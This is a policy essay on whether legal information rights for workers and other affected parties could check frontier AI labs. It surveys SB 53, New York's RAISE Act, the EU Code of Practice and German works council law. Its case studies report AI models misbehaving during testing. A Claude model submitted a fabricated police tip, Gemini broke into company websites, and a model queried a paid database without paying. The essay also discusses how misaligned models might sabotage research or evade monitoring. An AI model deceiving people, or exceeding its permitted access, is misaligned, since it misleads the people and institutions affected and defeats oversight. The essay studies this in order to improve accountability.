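# Statutory information rights for affected parties as a check on frontier AI deployment

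## What is an information right, and who is affected by frontier AI?

An information right is a legal entitlement to receive specified facts from an organisation, without any say in its decisions. In many countries, employees' elected representatives hold such rights, and employers must tell them about new technology. Some countries also require hazardous plants to inform people nearby. A legislature could similarly require frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report at fixed intervals to bodies of workers or other people affected by the models. The aim would be external oversight, meaning scrutiny by a body that the lab neither appoints nor controls. A small incident from 2026 illustrates some of the uses and limits of such a duty.

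On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the lab Anthropic, filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved killing, although it had none. Anthropic had set the model to perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which had the police form, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The fullest account is *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a site that follows AI incidents. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields empty and described seeing someone "matching the description", but the website contained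 no description of the killer.

The tip did little harm. It was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police, who later found it in the site's records. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and, by the police's account in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), told them on 7 October. The department called this two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". The full delay was 81 days, of which Anthropic took 72 to find out what its model had done and nine to tell the police. A duty to disclose alone would have applied only to those nine days.

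### Three rights of rising power

Suppose an insurance company wants to install software that listens to its claims handlers' phone calls and scores each call. The employees have a works council, a body elected by the staff that has statutory rights against the employer. How much the council can do about the software depends on which kind of right it has.

An information right entitles the council to certain facts. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) propose that these facts cover which systems the employer uses, what data and criteria shape important decisions, and how the systems affect working conditions. At the insurer, the council would learn what the software records, what lowers a score and whether scores affect pay. The insurer would not have to ask whether the council approves of the system.

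A consultation right requires the insurer to present the plan to the council before deciding, hear the council's opinion and, usually, reply to it. The council might propose keeping scores out of disciplinary files. The insurer can refuse, give its reasons and install the software unchanged.

Codetermination, in the narrow sense, is a right to withhold consent. The insurer cannot switch the software on until the council agrees or an arbitrator rules in the insurer's favour. (The word also has a wider sense, which takes in employees' seats on company boards.)

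Each of these rights depends on the weaker ones, because a council cannot give a useful opinion on software, or bargain over its consent, if nobody has described the software to it. The usual complaint about information rights is that having a weaker right does not secure the stronger ones. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that hearing about a system shortly before installation gives workers no real influence, and they want collective bargaining to cover the design of such systems as well as their introduction. *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain* (Collins and Atkinson, 2023) describes a similar view among labour lawyers, that workers must have a voice over the deployment of algorithmic management, which is software that wholly or partly automates what managers do. Euronews (2025) reported that European unions have asked for a guarantee that workers can review any algorithmic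 decision their management makes, though this would apply only after the decision and would give nobody a say over whether the system is introduced.

Information is still useful, but it is weak when it comes late and alone. The argument for starting with information, the weakest right, is mostly political. A legislature that would never let outsiders veto a model's release might still require the lab to tell them about it.

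### External and internal deployment

External deployment means making a model available to customers or the public. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model inside the company, for example to write code or do AI research. A model can be deployed both ways at once. Anthropic introduced Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, the date on its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), so by the following July outsiders had been able to try the model for about nine months. That access did not help the Philadelphia police, because the tip came from Anthropic's own testing.

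Definitions differ on whether such a case counts as internal deployment. Earlier work counted only systems that nobody outside the developer could use, which would exclude Haiku 4.5. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model the lab uses for "privileged" work such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining the lab's core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This definition probably covers the Philadelphia run, and it suits oversight better because the risk depends far more on what the model is doing than on who else may buy it.

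Independent testers sometimes get access to an externally deployed model before release, and anyone with an account can probe it afterwards, but outsiders cannot probe a model deployed only internally. Internal deployments have no launch date, because labs keep retraining, connecting and redeploying their internal systems. Labs also have reasons not to disclose details of this work. Competitors would learn about a lab's research strategy from the share of computing power it gives to internal work, and a precise description of how it monitors its models could help someone, or a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend), evade the monitoring.

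So outsiders mostly know what labs volunteer. Among the examples Charnock and colleagues collect, OpenAI mentioned that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic wrote that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development. Labs have gone further once, in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each voluntarily gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

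The harm could be more serious than a police tip marked as spam. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model used for AI research could manipulate safety studies, plant exploitable flaws in code or poison the training data of its successors. The damage would then reach the public later, in a product whose testers did not know where to look for it. They propose regular reports on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models, with a summary for the public and the sensitive details for regulators and trusted evaluators. They do not include any body elected by workers or other affected people among the recipients.

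### Four groups of affected people

An affected party is a person or group whose work, safety or interests change because of a deployment, whether or not they have a contract with the lab. Four groups fit this definition, and they differ greatly in how close they are to the decision to deploy.

Lab staff are the affected group closest to frontier AI. They use the internal models every day, and the models change their jobs early. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made its own staff four times as productive on average, which is mixed news for those who write code for a living. Staff know far more than any outsider, but a lab can restrict a new model to certain teams, so even an engineer may not know which models other teams are using.

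Employees of firms that use the models are a much larger group. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey of small and mid-sized companies in the EU, in which 42 per cent said they already used AI or algorithmic management and 36 per cent said they used it to monitor performance. EFF, an American digital-rights group, cites a higher figure from the European Trade Union Confederation, 79 per cent of European firms. Neither figure is specific to frontier models, and much of this software is surely far simpler, so the figures indicate how many workplaces frontier models could reach rather than how many they have reached. A study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, associates algorithmic performance monitoring with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family, although this association does not show that the monitoring causes them.

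Unlike lab staff, these employees work for a company that chooses the AI system but knows less about the model inside it than the lab that built it. Social Europe's *Workers’ rights* reports that many shop stewards, the union's representatives in a workplace, are unaware of the systems their company uses, and that managers often do not know the details or understand the risks either. The insurer's works council could therefore use all its rights and still learn only what the insurer knows. A right to information from the lab would avoid this limit. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to stay responsible for software they buy, and vendors to be accountable for flawed systems as well.

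Data workers label the examples that models learn from, rate models' answers and moderate disturbing content. Many work for contractors, often in a different country from the lab. The lab's choices about what a model should learn or refuse determine what these workers look at all day, but it is usually the contractor that owes them duties under labour law.

Affected parties also include the wider public, meaning everyone a model affects without any working relationship. Examples are the Philadelphia police, the families of murder victims whose cases depend on honest tips, and the state agency whose database Claude Mythos 5 queried without paying the fee, in another of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed that October. The public has the broadest interest but is the least organised. It has no membership list or elected council, and it is not obvious who would receive a report if a lab sent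 one.

The four groups would also ask for different facts. A claims handler wants to know how the score works, a moderator wants to know what material is coming, and a police department wants to know whether a lab is letting models operate unchecked on the department's website. A single report could easily satisfy none of them, which matters for deciding who should hold the right.

### When disclosure becomes a check

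Telling people something does not by itself restrain anybody. Disclosure works as a check on a lab only if five conditions hold:

1. The lab makes the disclosure.
2. It comes before the decision it concerns.
3. The recipients can understand it and verify it.
4. The recipients may use it.
5. The lab bears a consequence if it ignores them.

If any one of these is missing, the others are not enough. A full and prompt report is useless to people who cannot understand it. Experts who understand it but must keep it secret cannot raise an alarm, and the lab can ignore an alarm if it loses nothing by carrying on. A heavy penalty for ignoring objections does not help if the recipients never learned the facts they would have objected to.

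Labs do not reliably meet even the first condition. During a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into websites belonging to three real companies, and Google disclosed this only when the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to reporting by The Verge that Bot Mutiny summarises. Labs also cannot report what they have not noticed, which is why Anthropic had nothing to disclose for 72 days in the Philadelphia case. A duty to report may even make labs less likely to notice problems. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could lead developers to examine their own practices less closely, for fear of what they would have to reveal. A duty to monitor should therefore probably accompany an information right.

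The second condition is simple enough to apply to the insurer, whose decision has a date, but internal deployment often has none. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a report whenever a lab's use of its internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They reason that a fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while reports tied to changes can be more informative but depend on the lab to monitor itself. The Philadelphia dates suggest that periodic reports suit ongoing practices, but that incidents need separate notices. A 90-day cycle might have reported the tip even later than the 81 days that annoyed the police. But the decision that mattered was the earlier one to let a model act on randomly chosen live websites, and a periodic report describing that practice could have reached someone with reason to object before July.

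The police were unusually well placed to verify, since they had their own records and the tip. But they could not check what instructions the model had received, or whether it had sent similar messages elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues concede that reports on internal deployments are generally hard to confirm without access to the models and the systems around them, and that a lab could understate its risks. They still think labs have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later hold their published statements against them. That reassurance seems weak, because it relies on the truth coming out some other way. Access allows much more thorough checks. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, but few works councils have someone with his expertise.

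The fourth condition concerns what recipients may do with what they learn. A confidentiality duty legally bans them from passing it on. This differs from a lab withholding the facts from them. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their own request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Charnock and colleagues would put much of the sensitive detail under non-disclosure agreements, and there is a good case for doing so with security information. But a ban also limits what recipients can tell the public. The Philadelphia police were under no such ban, so they could issue a press release that named the website, gave the minute of the submission and criticised the company.

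It is less clear whether the criticism had consequences for Anthropic. Anthropic made a substantial change by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. But it announced this in the same report that disclosed the incidents, two days after it first contacted the police, so their displeasure can hardly have been the main reason. Writing about a recent EU law on platform workers, EFF makes the general point that legal rights don't guarantee protection in practice, and that workers are rarely in a position to challenge their bosses in court or before a regulator without the support of a union or another advocate.

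Of the three kinds of right, only codetermination supplies the consequence itself, because the software can't be turned on without consent. Consultation at least secures the second condition. A bare information right secures the first, and also the second if the statute requires disclosure early enough. With a bare information right, the consequence has to come from a union that can strike, a court, a regulator, a newspaper, or customers who can switch to another lab.

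## What must AI labs disclose today, and who receives it?

Frontier labs must send their most detailed reports to government offices, while workers and other affected people receive only what a lab publishes for everyone. These duties come from California's SB 53, which is in force; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the binding EU AI Act. All three cover internal deployment to some extent, but mostly through reports that the public cannot read.

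### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the Act's duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report at each release and report serious incidents, but the Act's fines apply only to large ones.

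Nearly everything in the Act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The harm to a claims handler who loses a promotion because of her call scores falls far below this threshold, as does the harm to a data worker who reviews distressing images. The Act therefore requires labs to report on dangers to the public at large, but not on most of the effects on working life that a works council would ask about.

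Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must review it at least once a year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report with each model release. The report includes basic product information, such as the release date and supported languages, but large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a lab can comply by publishing it at the same time as the model, which gives nobody outside the lab time to object before the release.

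A lab needs no transparency report for a model it keeps inside the lab, because the Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. For internal use, the main duty is a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk", which large developers send every three months to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. A lab can set another reasonable schedule by writing to the office, and the office does not have to agree. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify what the summary should contain. The Act also gives the office no express power to demand the assessment behind the summary. The lab's own framework largely determines how often it assesses internal risks, and a lab that did so twice a year would presumably have little new to summarise in the other two quarters.

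Deadlines for reporting incidents are firmer. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, but it does not have to tell the people in danger.

Few incidents are critical under the Act. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by a loss of control or by someone stealing or tampering with a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police fits none of these categories. Gemini's entry into three companies' websites apparently doesn't either, since no account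 mentions injuries or damage on anything like the required scale. Even if the tip had counted, the 15-day reporting period would have started on 28 September, when Anthropic found it, so a report nine days later would have been on time.

The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through California's Public Records Act. Inside the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see documents about internal use. The legislature justified this secrecy in the Act on the grounds that the documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office must send lawmakers a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). That report leaves out the internal-use summaries,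 which have no public version. Labs may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full text for five years.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue over violations, and the maximum penalty for each is $1 million. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest labs.

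### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment containing the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment moved the law much closer to California's SB 53. The text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same definition of catastrophic risk, and nearly the same rules on frameworks and transparency reports, so a lab that complies with SB 53 will already meet most of New York's requirements.

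Where the two differ, New York is usually stricter. It requires labs to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Labs must also send a summary of internal risks every three months to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one.

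Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to file a statement every two years that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. A developer that has not filed may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held lab must list everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more. The labs pay for running the system.

The Act's secrecy rules are similar to California's. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from the state's freedom-of-information law, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422, which looks like a drafting slip. The slip probably won't help anyone who requests the reports, because the Act separately requires the office to let labs submit them confidentially and to restrict access. The office may pass them to other government bodies. From 2028 it must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly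 report with anonymised information about incidents.

The Act creates no private right of action, so someone harmed by a lab's failure to report could not sue under it. But the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to make labs publish more without a new statute, although the provision does not mention workers.

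### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models on the EU market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. A lab can choose how to fulfil them, but if it follows the EU's Code of Practice, regulators presume that it complies.

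The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission adjusts it.

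The central document is the Model Report, which labs send to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The lab must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It must supply all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the office can form its own view. It must also describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. This is far more than either American regulator will receive. But the duty to file begins when a lab places a model on the market, so a model that it uses only internally gets no Model Report of its own.

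The report is due by the time of release, but a lab acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days afterward if it sends an interim one. The lab must update the report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. It must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

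For serious incidents, the deadlines depend on the harm, and run from the day the lab learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

These categories are much wider than California's. Gemini's entry into the three companies' websites might well have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the last category could include some harms at work, such as unlawful discrimination. The lab sends its report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The report must identify "the victim or affected group", but the lab does not have to send that group a copy.

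The AI Office receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires, and must keep it confidential under the AI Act. The public gets summaries of the framework and Model Reports "as necessary", which leaves open when a summary is necessary.

The Code is voluntary, so penalties come from the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could request information, demand access to models or order recalls. The Act as adopted in 2024 also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million and rises with turnover above that, whereas the American maximums do not rise with company size.

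### What the published frameworks tell outsiders

The safety framework is the main document that affected people can read under the American laws. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

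Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for a young industry, and the researchers assessed written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Still, they calculated that a company could score 54 per cent just by adopting the best commitment any of its peers had made on each criterion.

Much of the problem is vague wording. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions such as pausing development, and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. This vagueness also weakens SB 53, which fines a lab for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The fine may even encourage labs to write vaguely, since vague commitments are harder to break.

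They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments from one version to the next without a clear justification. The American laws should help here, because a lab must now publish its reasons for a material change within 30 days. A union or a journalist could compare the two versions and ask about the difference.

### What a report on internal models could contain

The American laws require a summary of internal risks but do not list its contents. Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposal partly to fill this gap. They sort the disclosures into four categories:

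- Capabilities: how the internal models relate to the public ones and where they are clearly ahead, how they score on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the computing power for running models internally goes to them.
- Usage: which tasks the models do, whether they typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
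- Safety mitigations: what monitoring and controls the lab has, how it has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily humans can monitor them.
- Governance: which uses the lab prohibits, what rules apply to staff, which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how it reviews its practices, and roughly how many employees have access.

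They considered asking for the number of internal deployments and how long each had been running, but gave these lower priority than facts about tasks, autonomy and monitoring.

Disclosing each category of information has drawbacks for the lab. News that a lab had shifted computing power to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. To avoid this, the lab could publish rough or normalised figures and give regulators the exact ones. It could also tell regulators immediately which model family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public a little later. Embarrassment is harder to avoid: a lab whose models work with little supervision may not want anyone to know, and Charnock and colleagues accept that confidential reporting cannot stop a regulator from being alarmed. They also worry that a lab could use a competitor's weaker governance as a reason not to improve its own.

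Because of these costs they put four items first:

1. Which worrying behaviours the lab monitors, and how it plans to respond to them.
2. How the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones.
3. What safety mitigations it has for the internal models.
4. What proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what methods.

The main argument for the first three is that labs already disclose something similar or have promised to. OpenAI describes how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic's policy commits it to cover internal models in its risk reports if they may pose risks beyond those of its public models. The fourth would probably be the most useful to an outsider. Because it is a number, readers could track it across reports, and a fall would mean that more errors or sabotage could pass unnoticed into the next model.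 Charnock and colleagues suggest that a later version could also count the defects that reviewers find, but that this data might belong in private reports because it could reveal gaps in oversight. However, an outside overseer would want to know about those gaps.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a standalone report to an extra section in the document that accompanies a new model, because internal research that does not lead to a release might otherwise go unreported. They would have labs report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, so somebody has to decide what is significant. They describe a suggestion by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to link reports to the lab's safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. The lab would report whenever something invalidated this argument. It would write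 at length after a big jump in capability, but could mostly reaffirm the previous report after a quiet quarter. Charnock and colleagues would still require the lab to report any new use of a model for privileged work, even if it thought the old safety case covered that use. Linking reports to the safety case is a sensible way to limit paperwork, but it relies on the lab to notice that its own argument has failed.

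Until the risks of disclosure are clearer, they leave it to the labs to decide what goes into the public summary and what goes into the fuller version for regulators and trusted third parties such as METR. They expect most of the cost to come from setting up the system, and each report should be fairly cheap after that. A lab could produce the public summary partly by redacting the confidential summary it already owes to California. By the same reasoning, another version for a body of workers or other affected people would add little to the cost of writing, though deciding what to redact would be harder.

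### Who receives each disclosure

The table sets out the main periodic and incident reports, with the proposal by Charnock and colleagues in the last row for comparison.

| Disclosure | When it is due | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE: safety framework | Yearly review; 30 days after a material change | The published version | The text, minus redactions |
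| SB 53 and RAISE: transparency report | By the model's release | The published version | The text, minus redactions |
| SB 53: internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the lab sets | Summary, to the Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| RAISE: internal-use summary | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Summary, to the Department of Financial Services | Nothing |
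| SB 53: incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24-hour notice, to an appropriate authority | No individual reports; anonymised yearly report to lawmakers from 2027 |
| RAISE: incident report | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report, to the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notice, to an appropriate authority | No individual reports; anonymised yearly report to lawmakers from 2028 |
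| EU Code: safety framework | Five business days after the lab confirms it | Unredacted text, to the AI Office | Summary, "as necessary" |
| EU Code: Model Report | By release; six-monthly for the most capable models | Nearly unredacted text, to the AI Office | Summary, "as necessary" |
| EU Code: incident report | 2 to 15 days | Report, to the AI Office and national authorities | No individual reports |
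| Proposal: Charnock and colleagues | After a significant change, or every 90 days | Fuller report, to regulators and trusted third parties | High-level summary |

None of the three sets of rules requires a report specifically for lab staff, employees of a lab's customers, data workers or other people affected by the lab's AI.

Affected parties appear in the rules, but usually as sources of information. Members of the public in California and New York can report a critical safety incident to the state. The agency must review reports from labs but "may" review those from the public. In California, lab staff who work on catastrophic risk have whistleblower protection, which lets them pass on what they already know but does not entitle them to information about the models. In the EU, the European Commission text lists community consultations and "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders"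 among the methods a lab might use to learn about its models' effects. A lab could hold such a dialogue and report the results to the AI Office without telling the participants anything.

SB 53 gives labour organisations one formal role, on a planned consortium that would design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints representatives of "impacted workforce labor organizations" to three of the consortium's 14 seats. The consortium receives none of the labs' reports. It can start only if the state funds it, and the Act dissolves it once it has delivered its plan.

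## What does the law already let worker representatives know about new technology?

In much of Europe, employers must tell works councils or unions about new workplace technology before they introduce it, and German works councils can block some of it. These laws get information to the people whose work will change, which the AI laws in California, New York and the EU mostly do not. But the workplace laws mostly cover how a system will affect the employer's own staff, and seldom cover how the employer's products might affect anyone else.

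### Germany's Works Constitution Act

German employee representatives gained information and consultation rights in 1920, according to Hogan Lovells' *Works Constitution in Germany* (2025). The present Works Constitution Act dates from 1972, and an amendment in 2021 added AI to it by name. Staff can elect a council in any establishment (roughly, a site) with at least five permanent employees, but nobody obliges them to. The Act, which the legal publisher juris offers in an official English translation, gives a council different powers over different subjects. Five provisions matter most for technology:

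| Section | Subject | Type of right | Can the council block the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Anything the council needs for its duties | Information | No |
| 90 | Planned technical systems, working procedures and uses of AI | Information and consultation | No |
| 87(1) no. 6 | Devices that can monitor staff | Codetermination | Yes, until it agrees or an arbitration committee rules |
| 106 | The company's finances and business plans | Information and consultation, through a committee | No |
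| 111 | Major changes that could seriously disadvantage staff | Information and consultation | No, but it can secure compensation |

Section 80 obliges the employer to give the council comprehensive information in good time for all its duties. These include checking that the employer obeys laws and safety rules, and promoting equality, health and secure employment. The council can ask for documents it needs at any time, and the employer may have to provide knowledgeable staff to answer its questions. If the council has to assess AI, the Act presumes that it needs an outside expert. The information must also cover people who work there without a contract with the employer, including their tasks and how long they will stay. A council could therefore ask about a contractor's staff who label data on site, but probably not about people doing the same work for a contractor abroad.

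Section 90 comes closest in the Act to a duty to disclose new technology. The employer must tell the council about plans for technical systems, jobs and working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and submit the necessary documents. It must then discuss the effects on employees early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan, though the Act does not specify a number of days. After that discussion, the employer can proceed with the plan unchanged, with one exception in section 91. If a change puts a special burden on staff and obviously contradicts established findings of ergonomics, the council can demand relief and get a binding ruling. This exception will rarely help with AI assistants, because research on working with them is too new to have established much.

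The veto is in section 87(1) no. 6, which covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Germany's Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "capable of", so the employer's intentions do not matter. Any software that records which employee did what can qualify, including much ordinary office software.

If the works council and the employer cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair votes only if the others are tied. The committee's ruling replaces the missing agreement, and the employer pays the costs. So the council can stop the employer from acting alone, but the committee can impose the employer's terms if it finds them reasonable. The council cannot call a strike, which the Act reserves for unions. If the two sides reach a deal, the works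 agreement binds the employer directly. On subjects like monitoring, it stays in force after either side cancels it, until a new one replaces it.

Section 106 concerns the business as a whole. A company with more than 100 permanent employees must have an economic committee (the English translation calls it a finance committee) of three to seven employees appointed by the works council. Management must inform it about investment programmes, plans to rationalise production, new working methods and any other project that may materially affect employees' interests. *Der Wirtschaftsausschuss nach dem Betriebsverfassungsgesetz* (2025), from the Bavarian business association vbw, notes that the list is not exhaustive. Management must also explain what its plans mean for staffing and supply documents, except those that would endanger trade secrets. The committee discusses the plans with management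 and reports to the works council. It should meet monthly, so it receives something close to periodic disclosure.

Section 111 applies when a company with more than 20 employees plans a change that could seriously disadvantage a large part of its staff. Examples are closing a site, fundamentally reorganising it, or introducing fundamentally new working methods. The employer must inform the council fully and in good time, consult it, and try to agree on whether, when and how the change will happen. The council cannot force an agreement on those points, but it can usually force a "social plan", which compensates staff for what they lose, because the conciliation committee can impose one. The council's rights could therefore make a large AI project more expensive, but the employer could still go ahead.

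### An insurer introduces an AI assistant

Suppose the insurer with the call-scoring software now wants an AI assistant, built on a frontier model, that summarises claims files and drafts letters to policyholders. The insurer has 600 employees at one German site. Claims handlers will log in with company accounts, and the system will record each prompt, who wrote it and when. Management starts comparing suppliers in January and hopes to launch in September.

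The economic committee should probably hear about the plan first, because a large software purchase is part of the investment programme and the assistant is a new working method. In January or February, management would explain roughly what it wants to buy and how many claims handlers it expects to need afterwards. The committee can question the figures and warn the works council.

The works council's own right under section 90 also starts at the planning stage. The insurer should come to it while real alternatives remain, so a presentation after signing the contract is probably too late. The Act does not itemise the "necessary documents", but for this project they would reasonably include:

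- a description of the assistant and the tasks it will do
- the data it will process, and who can see the logs
- the supplier's documentation, as far as the insurer has it
- the planned changes to jobs, targets, training and staff numbers

The council can then use section 80 to request any missing information it needs, such as the results of a trial. It might propose giving handlers extra time to check the assistant's letters, since they will have to correct its mistakes. The insurer must seriously discuss the proposal but may reject it.

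Because the logs record what each handler did and when, section 87(1) no. 6 applies, and the insurer may not launch the assistant until the council agrees. The council might insist that the insurer delete the logs after 30 days and never use them in appraisals. If talks fail in July, a conciliation committee could approve the assistant on roughly those terms, and the launch may slip from September to November. A council can also use this leverage to seek things it has no right to, such as a promise of no redundancies, and an insurer in a hurry may well agree.

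Other rights depend on what the insurer does next. If the assistant changes the work so much that handlers lack the necessary skills, the council and the insurer decide on retraining together, and the conciliation committee settles disputes. If the insurer uses AI to draft criteria for whom to transfer or dismiss, the council must approve them. The insurer must also consult the council before each dismissal, or the dismissal is void. If it reorganises the whole claims department around the assistant, section 111 probably applies, with a social plan for those who lose out.

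By the launch, the council could know a good deal about the assistant's role in the office but rather little about the model inside it, because the insurer can pass on only what its supplier disclosed. The council's rights also don't directly cover harm to a policyholder whose valid claim the assistant summarises wrongly. The council could raise the problem as one of workload or of who gets the blame, and a sensible insurer would listen, but the council does not represent policyholders.

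### The Hamburg ChatGPT ruling

A small change to this example removes the veto. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court ruled on a case brought by a works council at a global medical technology company. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) reports that the company had encouraged staff to use ChatGPT voluntarily and sent out guidelines and a manual. According to the employment law firm Littler, staff used the tool in a web browser and had to get private accounts at their own expense.

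The group works council, which represents staff across a group of companies, considered this a gross violation of its rights. It wanted a temporary injunction to block ChatGPT and other AI tools and to remove the guidelines from the intranet (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

The court refused the council's request, which relied on three parts of section 87(1), listed by the blog Employment Law Worldview as nos. 1, 6 and 7. No. 1 covers rules about employees' conduct, such as a dress code, but German courts exclude instructions about how to do the work itself, and the Hamburg court treated the ChatGPT guidelines as such instructions. No. 7 covers health and safety rules, and the court found that the council had no right under it either.

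The argument about no. 6 is the most interesting for AI oversight. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the court saw no risk of surveillance because staff used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through the browser. The court assumed that ChatGPT's maker recorded what users typed, but the employer had no access to those records, so any pressure from being watched did not come from the employer. The council had rights against the employer but not against ChatGPT's maker, which held the data.

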